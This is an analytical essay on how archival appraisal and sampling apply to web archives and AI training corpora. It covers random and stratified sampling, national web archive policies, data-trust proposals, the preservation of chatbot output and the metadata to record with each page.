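When archivists have thousands of similar files, such as student records or police reports, they sometimes keep only a sample. Millar describes three ways to do this: using random numbers to choose files, keeping every tenth file, or deliberately keeping a certain type, such as every police report involving a firearm. Simple rules can go wrong. For example, keeping only the files for surnames beginning with "Mac" would hardly reduce a Scottish collection.

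Suppose the archivist keeps a random 3% of the forum's threads, or 1,200. If a dialect word appears in 10% of all threads, the sample gives that share with a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,200) ≈ 0.017

A linguist's estimate would therefore be accurate to within about 1.7 percentage points. But a word that appears in only five threads has about an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of being missing from the sample, and the flood thread has a 97% chance of being lost.

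Archivists who want the most informative records sometimes keep "fat files", the thickest files in a series. On the forum, these would be the longest threads. Keeping only these would save the flood thread and every long argument about parking, but lose thousands of short exchanges in which someone asked a question and got an answer.

Another option is to keep complete groups. Schellenberg describes a 3% sample of loan files from an American agency that lent money to poor farmers in the 1930s. The archivists chose typical counties in 134 farming areas and kept every file from each. A similar sample of the forum would keep every thread about a few villages, so a reader could follow the same neighbors for years. It would give less precise estimates for the whole valley than 1,200 scattered threads, because threads about the same village tend to be alike.

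Researchers can use a random sample to answer many questions that nobody had in mind when the archivist drew it, as long as the questions are about common things. Schellenberg was therefore too pessimistic when he doubted that statistical sampling suited archives. He reasoned that a statistician has to know how a sample will be used, but an archivist "preserves records for unknown uses".

### How web archives select

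National libraries come closest to Jenkinson's ideal when they crawl every site in a country's domain. Denmark's national web archive does this up to four times a year. It also crawls about a hundred chosen sites more often and builds special collections on two or three events a year.

Even a crawl of a whole domain involves selection. The UK's yearly domain crawl has normally stopped at 512 megabytes per site. At 50 kilobytes of HTML per page, the valley forum would come to about 3 gigabytes, so the crawler would get roughly a sixth of it. Which pages it got would depend on the order in which it found the links, not on an archivist's judgment of their value.

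Libraries choose sites individually when they want complete copies that staff have checked. The National Library of Australia began doing this in 1996 with its PANDORA archive. Under the library's 2005 selection guidelines, a publication qualified if a significant part of it was about Australia. It could also qualify if an Australian had written it on a subject important to the country, or if a recognized Australian authority had written it and it added to international knowledge. The location of the server didn't matter. The library's priorities included government publications, conference papers and sites about current issues such as elections.

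The guidelines also excluded bulletin boards, chat rooms and discussion groups, so an Australian version of the valley forum would not have qualified. The policy makes sense for a library that treats websites as publications, but it leaves out much of the informal writing that has no printed substitute.

The library acknowledged that selecting sites this way required subjective guesses about what researchers would want. In 2005 it also began commissioning the Internet Archive to crawl the .au domain, and these crawls could capture forums that the guidelines excluded. The two approaches work well together because the crawls cover more sites and the library gives closer attention to the ones it selects.

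Some collections cover a single event. For example, the Library of Congress and its partners began saving pages about the attacks of 11 September 2001 that same day. A collection about the valley's flood would include the forum thread, the council's warnings and news reports, so readers could compare them. It would leave out the rest of the forum's 23 years of posts. It would also lack what people wrote about the river before anyone expected a flood, unless another crawl had saved it.

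### Training corpora as informal archives

The historian Eun Seo Jo and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru argued in a 2020 paper, *Lessons from Archives*, that people who build datasets should learn from archivists. They contrasted the planned collecting of archives with machine learning, where developers take whatever is easy to scrape. They recommended that developers write mission statements for their collections, involve the communities they collect from, share data through consortia and follow a professional code of ethics.

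Desai and colleagues extend the comparison to language models, describing training corpora as informal archives. Like archivists, corpus builders decide which material to include, how to describe it and who can use it. Filtering is a form of appraisal, since setting a quality threshold means judging what is worth keeping. But most builders say little about why they chose as they did. OpenAI, for example, listed the most common domains in its WebText corpus but gave no comprehensive documentation.

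These choices can affect models for years. Desai and colleagues give the example of BookCorpus, which academic researchers assembled to train a model that compared sentences. Google reused it to train BERT, an influential language model, and other developers then used it too. Critics later found problematic content and probable copyright violations in the corpus. The original researchers have stopped distributing it, but copies are still available elsewhere.

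Desai and colleagues recommend that builders make appraisal more open by recording what they excluded and why, providing tools for searching a corpus, and involving more people in setting the criteria. Recording exclusions would take little work. If a builder published a list of rejected sites with the reason for each, members of the valley forum could see that a filter had removed their posts, and another builder could reconsider whether to include them.

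Some archivists reply that this kind of borrowing neglects provenance, the basic principle of modern archives. AI researchers often use the word to mean tracing each item to its source and license, but archivists traditionally use it for a whole body of records from one creator. They keep those records together and in their original order because each record helps readers understand the others. A forum post reading "Same here, since Tuesday" is meaningless outside its thread, which might be about a burst water main. In more recent archival writing, those who shape a record also include moderators, the people it discusses and archivists themselves.

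This criticism is fair, and builders could easily address part of it by storing the thread, the position and the time with each post. Only someone who knew the forum could explain how the moderators worked. Archivists could also learn from dataset builders. The University of Pittsburgh's *New Open-Access Article* (2026) describes work by Frances Corry, who asks whether transparency practices developed for AI training data could help archives inform their users.

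The analogy fails in two ways. First, an archive keeps context so that a reader can understand a particular record, while a model learns statistical patterns from a large amount of text. A historian may spend a week on the flood thread, but it would barely affect a model trained on trillions of tokens. Second, an archivist can't recover a shredded file, but a corpus builder can redo the filtering if the raw captures survive.

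### Is storage cheap enough to keep everything?

Millar reports that many archivists and digital experts now favor keeping much more, or even everything, because storage has become so cheap and large collections are so useful for research. For plain text, they are right about the storage. An average Common Crawl crawl has 1.59 billion usable pages. If each page has 5 kilobytes of text, the total is:

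1.59 billion × 5 kilobytes ≈ 8 terabytes

That fits on one ordinary hard drive. All 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026 would take up about 560 terabytes, or two dozen large drives, even without compressing them or removing repeated pages.

Full captures need much more space. The table uses rough assumptions about the size of a page.

| What the archive keeps | Assumed size per page | Total for 1.59 billion pages |
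|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 5 kilobytes | 8 terabytes |
| HTML | 150 kilobytes | 240 terabytes |
| HTML with images, styles and scripts | 2.5 megabytes | 4,000 terabytes |

Web archives take up more space than plain text, but they keep photographs, links and layout, and often the visual cues that show who is replying to whom. Many older forums displayed smileys as small images, which text extraction usually removes, so "You should be in prison" followed by a wink then reads as a threat. Desai and colleagues also conclude that text-only corpora are no substitute for web archives.

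Archives are limited more by how fast they can fetch pages than by how much text they can store. A polite crawler that requests one page every five seconds could copy the valley forum's 60,000 pages in three and a half days. But if a large site gave four weeks' notice before closing, a crawler fetching ten pages a second could save only about 24 million pages. Cheap storage also doesn't give the archive a right to copy the private board, or to publish what members wrote there about their neighbors.

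People's time is scarcer still. Common Crawl's link graph contains about 90 million domains. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 1,600 hours a year would need more than 900 years. Software can sort them much faster, but with the biases of current filters. Archives also have continuing costs, and Millar advises them to estimate the total cost of ownership, including staff, equipment and security, before accepting a collection.

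An older objection to keeping everything is that it makes the valuable records harder to find. Schellenberg quotes a British warning that historians might be "submerged in the flood of written evidences". Search software has weakened this objection considerably, but it helps only people who can guess which words to look for.

Discarding a page's text after a crawler has fetched it saves almost no storage. All the posts on the valley forum would take up about 180 megabytes, at 300 bytes each. Archivists still need appraisal to decide which sites to fetch before they close, how often to return, which to capture with their images, and which a person should check and describe. For the forum, the best use of an archivist's time would be to persuade the owner to hand over the database and to ask the moderators how they ran the site.

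### Silences and unknown uses

Archivists call the people and events missing from a collection "silences." Michel-Rolph Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist, argued in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that silences enter history at several points: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to tell a story, and when they decide which stories matter. The valley forum has silences of each kind. The seasonal workers never joined, moderators deleted some posts, a crawler may stop after a sixth of the pages, and a historian may read only about the flood. A complete copy of the forum would fill only the gap left by the crawler.

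Some material is missing from archives on purpose, and Kieran Hegarty, who has studied national web archives, argues that archivists shouldn't treat every absence as a gap to fill. If a forum member deleted ten years of posts before the forum closed, archivists should hesitate before restoring them from an old crawl.

Choosing records for their predicted use can also leave gaps in the record. Jenkinson warned that nobody could predict what historians would need, and later archivists who disagreed with him about much else agreed on this. In Tschan's account, the German archivist Hans Booms called such predictions "archival futurology", and the American Gerald Ham complained that following research trends turned the archivist into a weathervane. A collector who chose web text only for its value to today's language models would make the same mistake. In 2010, few people would have expected ordinary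 forum arguments to become training material.

No selection method can be fair to every possible use. A random sample gives every thread the same chance of being kept, but it will probably miss the only thread about a particular flood. Choosing deliberately saves that thread but favors whatever the archivist considers important. Using both methods covers more possible uses than either alone.

Schellenberg thought complete consistency in judging informational value was undesirable, because one archive may preserve what another discards. If two archives each keep 30% of the same set of pages, 70% of the pages are lost when both use the same rule, but only 49% (0.7 × 0.7) are lost when their choices are independent.

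Archives should also record how they made each selection. Millar warns that if an archive keeps only the police reports involving firearms and doesn't explain this, researchers may think every incident involved a gun. Similarly, if a web archive keeps every thread about a flood but only a random 3% of the rest, later readers need to know this to judge how much people discussed the flood.

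## What would a collecting plan keep first, and who would hold it?

A sensible collecting plan would start by copying sites that are about to close and duplicating old captures that only one archive holds. Several institutions should keep the copies, since any one of them could lose its funding, its independence or its data. Researchers and archivists have proposed parts of such a plan, some to help new AI companies compete and others to preserve a historical record.

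### Plans for sharing and licensing text

Burden and colleagues suggest obliging companies that hold large collections of text from before 2022 to share them. A trusted holder, perhaps an international organization, would look after the data and collect a royalty each time a developer trained on it. The fee could depend on how much the training mattered to a commercial product, and non-commercial research could be free. The royalties would pay for upkeep and compensate the main contributors. The holder would also collect new text, as long as it could verify that people wrote it.

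Some of this data, such as e-mail, would be private. For sensitive text, the proposal includes federated learning, in which a developer's model trains where the data is stored and only the changes to the model leave the site.

Burden and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to a huge central store, which is that it would do great harm if hackers broke in or somebody secretly altered the data. The holder would also have to remain trustworthy for decades. They say the store would need strong legal and technical oversight, secure funding and political independence, and they would prefer competing public datasets to a single one.

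Compelling companies to share is also difficult. Under EU competition law, a newcomer would have to show that a company dominates its market and abuses that position by refusing access without good reason. Such cases take years. Germany added a rule on access to data in 2021, but it has not yet proved effective. Compulsory sharing would therefore probably need new laws, and pages will keep disappearing while governments negotiate them. Compulsory sharing is still the only one of these proposals designed mainly to open up old text that companies hold.

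*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national data trust, a public body whose trustees would manage training data on behalf of citizens. The trust would copy the web and license the text to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money could support people whose work the models learn from, for example through a fund for artists. Most pages in Common Crawl carry no license, so their authors keep all rights by default. Developers might welcome a trust with the legal power to license those pages, because it would reduce their legal risk.

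The trust would have to check that developers trained only on its text. Chan and colleagues suggest planting secret phrases in the licensed data, which a model trained on it should complete. A developer could pass this test while also training on other text, so the trust would also ask for saved versions of the model from different points in training. It would then rerun short stretches of the training to see whether the licensed text turns one version into the next. These checks would be expensive, and the researchers acknowledge that neither is yet reliable. Planted phrases would also mislead historians, so the trust would have to keep an unaltered master copy of the text and plant the phrases only in the copies it licenses.

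The trust's main weakness is its bargaining position. It would not ban scraping, so it would depend on regulation or incentives to bring developers to it. Developers may also need less human text as generated text improves. Chan and colleagues reply that this is a reason to set up the trust early. They also worry that a government could press it to remove inconvenient facts. They suggest giving it the independence of a central bank and an income from royalties, but a trust funded by royalties would have a reason to please AI companies.

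### Saving pages as they change

In *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving*, Yorulmazlar (2026) argues that website owners should archive pages as part of ordinary maintenance. Yorulmazlar's former school in Tehran had moved to a new domain without keeping its old site visible. To protect what remained, Yorulmazlar wrote a program that found the school's pages and submitted them to the Wayback Machine. It ran about 580 times between January and April 2026. Each run lasted about four hours, but a full pass would have taken 10 to 12, so the program shuffled the pages each time to give them roughly equal chances of being submitted.

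The program saved some pages more than fifty times, whether or not they had changed. Yorulmazlar considers this wasteful and would prefer that publishing software such as WordPress save the old version whenever an owner makes a meaningful change. This would record content drift with far fewer captures and put little burden on each owner, though an archive would still have to store the copies.

Such archiving can fail because it depends on owners and the services they use. GitHub, which ran the school program for free, switches off scheduled programs after 60 days without activity in a project, and Yorulmazlar noticed the shutoff only 12 days later. Automatic alerts would have helped there, but not with an abandoned site or an owner who removes a page to hide it, so outside crawlers would still be necessary.

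### Recording what models write

Collectors also have a reason to keep some AI-written text, as long as they label it and store it separately. Detectors often fail on text from models they weren't trained on. Many years from now, someone looking for the human-written pages in a 2024 crawl will need examples of what models wrote in 2024, and many of those models will be unavailable by then.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, built such a collection with 13 models. They gave each model the first 500 words of 500 English and 676 Czech human-written texts and asked it to continue. They kept the rest of each text for comparison. Their policy is to sample closed models first, because these run only on a company's servers and become unavailable when the company withdraws them. Anyone can store an open model and generate text with it later, when computing may use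 less energy. They missed the original GPT-3, which they describe as "probably lost forever", but sampled a later version, davinci-002, in mid-2024, before OpenAI discontinued it in early 2025.

For example, the phrase "a testament to the" appeared 163 times per million words in the generated English and never in the human texts. The human texts total only about a million words, so the phrase could be missing by chance even if people use it up to about three times per million words. Even at the models' rate, only about one in twelve 500-word pages would contain it. A single phrase therefore can't identify an AI-written page, but a detector can combine many such differences.

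One objection is that people seldom use a chatbot to continue a 500-word passage. Milička and colleagues partly address this with a set of texts that imitate ChatGPT's default behavior, but the collection covers only two languages. Several models also produced unusable Czech, which the researchers kept in a separate folder of failures.

The Internet Archive is recording chatbot output that is closer to everyday use. In *Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)*, Graham (2026) describes a project that regularly puts questions to many chatbots around the world and saves the questions and answers in the Wayback Machine. According to beSpacific's *Inside the old church where one trillion webpages are being saved*, staff write hundreds of prompts a day based on the news. KRDO, an American broadcaster, reports that the archive also saves the AI summaries in Google's search results.

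A chatbot may answer the archive differently from other users, so a saved answer can't prove what it told anyone else. Asking the same question repeatedly at least shows how much the answers vary. Collecting users' own conversations would better show what chatbots tell people, but it could expose private information. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 shared conversations on the Internet Archive, and some users may not have realized that sharing made them public. The archive avoids this problem in its own project by writing the questions itself.

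| Proposal | What it would keep | Main users | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden and colleagues | Text from before 2022, and newer text verified as human | AI developers, especially newcomers | Developers, through royalties |
| Chan and colleagues | Web text, user data and people's ratings of model answers | Commercial developers | Government, and developers through a share of revenue |
| Yorulmazlar | Old versions of pages as owners replace them | Communities and historians | Site owners and the receiving archive |
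| Milička and colleagues | Text from closed models, with the settings used | Linguists | The research project |
| Graham | Questions to chatbots and their answers | Researchers, journalists and policymakers | The Internet Archive |

### Who should hold the collection

The best arrangement would build on existing institutions. The Internet Archive and Common Crawl hold most of the old captures, and national libraries often have a legal right to keep copies of their country's sites. University repositories suit smaller collections that need careful description. Milička and colleagues, for example, deposited their collection in a Czech repository for language data that gives each collection a permanent identifier. At least two institutions in different countries should hold each file, so that one court order, budget cut or cyberattack can't remove every copy.

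Sealed test material needs a separate holder, and all holders need rules for access and complaints, which open publication alone doesn't provide. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts Common Voice, a speech collection that volunteers record for public use, with LAION-5B, an open image dataset whose creators left questions of consent and harmful content unsettled. Web archives also face the question of consent, because most people whose writing they hold never volunteered it. A holder should therefore be able to preserve a text without opening it for training and have a procedure for removal requests.

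Public money should pay for the basic collection. If a government later creates a royalty scheme, the income could pay for more collecting, but rescuing a forum that closes next month can't depend on it.

### Four questions for ranking material

The following plan is an illustration, and its examples and probabilities are invented. It ranks material by four questions:

- Is the text likely to vanish?
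- Does another copy exist?
- Can the collector show who wrote it and when?
- Does it fill a gap in period, language or community?

The answers to the first two questions together give the chance that the text will be lost unless this collector saves it:

chance of loss = chance that the page vanishes × chance that a vanished page has no other copy

Suppose a forum in a small language has a 95% chance of vanishing within five years, and a 90% chance of having no other copy if it does. The chance of loss is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. For hotel reviews on a large travel site, the figures might be 30% and 10%, giving a 3% chance of loss. Saving a forum page is about 28 times as likely to prevent a loss. The second probability in each case must cover only pages that vanish, because obscure pages tend both to disappear and to lack copies.

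| Material | Likely to vanish? | Another copy? | Author and date? | Fills a gap? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-language forum that closes next month | Yes | Probably not | Posts have dates, and moderators can describe the members | Language and community | Copy it now and ask for the database |
| Captures of small sites from 2014, held by one archive | Many live pages have gone | No | The capture date shows the text is at least that old | Period and community | Make a second copy |
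| Local newspaper that refuses crawlers | If the paper closes | Older articles only | The editor can explain how staff use AI | Community | Negotiate delayed access |
| New site with no incoming links | Unknown | Unlikely | The owner may be able to say | Perhaps | Include some in a random sample |
| New hotel reviews on a large site | Not soon | Probably | Hard to establish | No | Leave them to ordinary crawls |

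A collector should not exclude a text only because its author or date is unknown. Pew Research Center found that few crawled pages state a publication date, so a rule requiring both would reject most of the web and favor institutions over people who post under nicknames. A collector can use the question about author and date to choose between otherwise similar texts and to decide what extra evidence to gather.

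### Dividing a budget of one million pages

Deliberate choices miss whatever nobody thought to look for, so the plan also includes a random sample of one million pages. The six tiers that Visokay and colleagues defined by how well linked a domain is provide a way to divide it. Proportional allocation gives each tier the same share of the sample as it has of usable pages. Equal allocation gives every tier the same number. Square-root allocation falls between the two:

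pages for a tier = 1,000,000 × √(tier's share) / sum of √(share) over all six tiers

For the tail, this is 1,000,000 × √38.0 / 22.73, or about 271,200 pages. The figures in the table are rounded.

| Tier | Share of usable pages | Proportional | Equal | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4.2% | 42,000 | 166,700 | 90,200 |
| Upper-middle | 5.1% | 51,000 | 166,700 | 99,400 |
| Middle | 9.4% | 94,000 | 166,700 | 134,900 |
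| Lower-middle | 15.0% | 150,000 | 166,700 | 170,400 |
| Bottom | 28.3% | 283,000 | 166,700 | 234,000 |
| Tail | 38.0% | 380,000 | 166,700 | 271,200 |

If the collector draws the sample from an average crawl, with 1.59 billion usable pages, the rules give individual pages very different chances.

| Allocation | Chance for a page in the top tier | Chance for a page in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 in 1,590 | 1 in 1,590 |
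| Equal | 1 in 401 | 1 in 3,625 |
| Square root | 1 in 741 | 1 in 2,228 |

Proportional allocation gives every page the same chance of selection, so most of the sample comes from small businesses, clubs and personal sites. Equal allocation makes a page on a famous domain nine times as likely to be selected as a page in the tail. It suits researchers who want to compare tiers, especially if they divide the tiers further. If they split the top tier into 100 equal groups by language and year, each group would have 420 pages under proportional allocation and 1,667 under equal allocation. For a word that appears on 10% of pages, the margin of error would be about 2.9 percentage points with 420 pages and 1.4 with 1,667.

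Square-root allocation still favors well-linked pages, but only by a factor of three. Visokay and colleagues used a version of it to choose domains for their study because they wanted both many small sites and good coverage of the most central ones. Their version averaged each tier's share of pages with its share of PageRank, and they took every domain in the top tier.

Proportional allocation is the better choice for a preservation plan. Pages on the most central domains are the most likely to have copies elsewhere, so giving them extra places would mostly duplicate other collections. Whichever rule a collector uses, part of the budget should go to sites that the crawler never found, which can be identified from lists such as Slovakia's domain register.

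### Why every page needs its inclusion probability

If some pages were more likely to be sampled than others, a simple count from the sample will be wrong for the whole crawl. Suppose a word appears on 2% of pages in each of the four upper tiers and 6% of pages in the bottom and tail tiers. Weighting each group by its share of the crawl gives the word's true share, 0.337 × 2% + 0.663 × 6%, or about 4.65% of pages.

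As in the earlier example of the newspaper and the small sites, weighting each page by 1/π, where π is its inclusion probability, corrects the count:

estimated share = sum of 1/π for pages with the word / sum of 1/π for all sampled pages

The table leaves out chance variation.

| Allocation | Simple count | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 4.65% | 4.65% |
| Equal | 3.33% | 4.65% |
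| Square root | 4.02% | 4.65% |

With equal allocation, each top-tier page represents 401 pages and each tail page represents 3,625. A researcher who didn't know these weights would underestimate the word's share by more than a quarter.

Collectors often choose sites first and then pages within them, so recording the tier alone isn't enough. If a collector picks one site in 100 and keeps 10 of its 50 pages, each page's chance of being kept is 1/100 × 10/50, or 1 in 500. Visokay and colleagues recorded the figures for both steps. Nobody could reliably reconstruct those figures years later, because the number of pages on the site would have changed.

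Pages that a collector saves deliberately need a different label. The forum that closes next month was certain to enter the collection, so each of its pages represents only itself. If a later user mistook these pages for part of the random sample and gave each a weight of 1,590, a forum with 60,000 pages would count as about 95 million.

### The problem with the least linked sites

Sites in the tail present a conflict because they are probably the least preserved but also have the highest AI-written share. The evidence on preservation is indirect. SlashGear's *One Of The Internet's Most Important Websites* relays the Internet Archive's explanation that well-linked sites are more likely to enter the archive, and older studies found far fewer copies of obscure pages than of popular ones. The evidence on AI-written text is stronger. The tail's AI-written share was 27.5% in August 2026, whereas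 no tier was above 4.9% in 2019. Visokay and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the overall increase since December 2021 to the two lowest tiers.

Proportional allocation would give the tail 380,000 pages. If all of them came from the August 2026 crawl, about 275,500 would be free of AI text. If 300,000 came from 2019 captures and 80,000 from the 2026 crawl, at least 343,300 would be free of AI text (285,300 from 2019 and 58,000 from 2026), or about 25% more.

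An early capture is worth more than this difference suggests, because its date shows that a chatbot didn't write the text, and the live page may have since disappeared or changed owners. Collectors can't make new captures from 2019, but they can copy the ones that exist.

Collectors should keep capturing new pages from the tail, because most of them still contain no AI text and older captures don't include current events or speech. But they should spend more effort on each page. A short message asking a site's owner who writes its text could be more useful than another hundred captures from unknown sites.

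### What to store with each text

Every text needs a small record that stays with it through copying and filtering. The example is a page from the imaginary valley forum.

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capture | The HTML and headers exactly as the server sent them | Others can redo the extraction |
| Time | The date and second of the fetch, in universal time | It gives the latest time the text can have been written |
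| Address | The full address of page 3 of the flood thread | Readers can find earlier and later captures and the rest of the thread |
| Checksum | A code computed from the stored file | It reveals later changes to the file |
| Terms of use | The robots.txt file, license and site terms on that day | Later users can see what the owner allowed |
| Reason for selection | "Forum closing; chosen deliberately", or the random-sampling rule and inclusion probability | Researchers can weight the page correctly |

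Where possible, the record should also include what the owner or author says about the use of AI. Detector scores and estimated dates belong in separate files.

A checksum doesn't prove a date by itself. Burden and colleagues warn that date stamps are easy to change, and anyone who altered a stored page could also compute a new checksum. The collector should therefore compute each checksum from the page and its fetch time together, and send each day's checksums to another institution. If checksums recomputed in 2040 match that institution's copies, neither the text nor the recorded time has changed since the day they were sent.

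AI-written samples need the same record, along with the exact model version, the prompt and the settings. Milička and colleagues store the complete response from each company's server, including the probabilities of alternative words where the company provides them. Those probabilities could help someone build a better detector after the model is no longer available.
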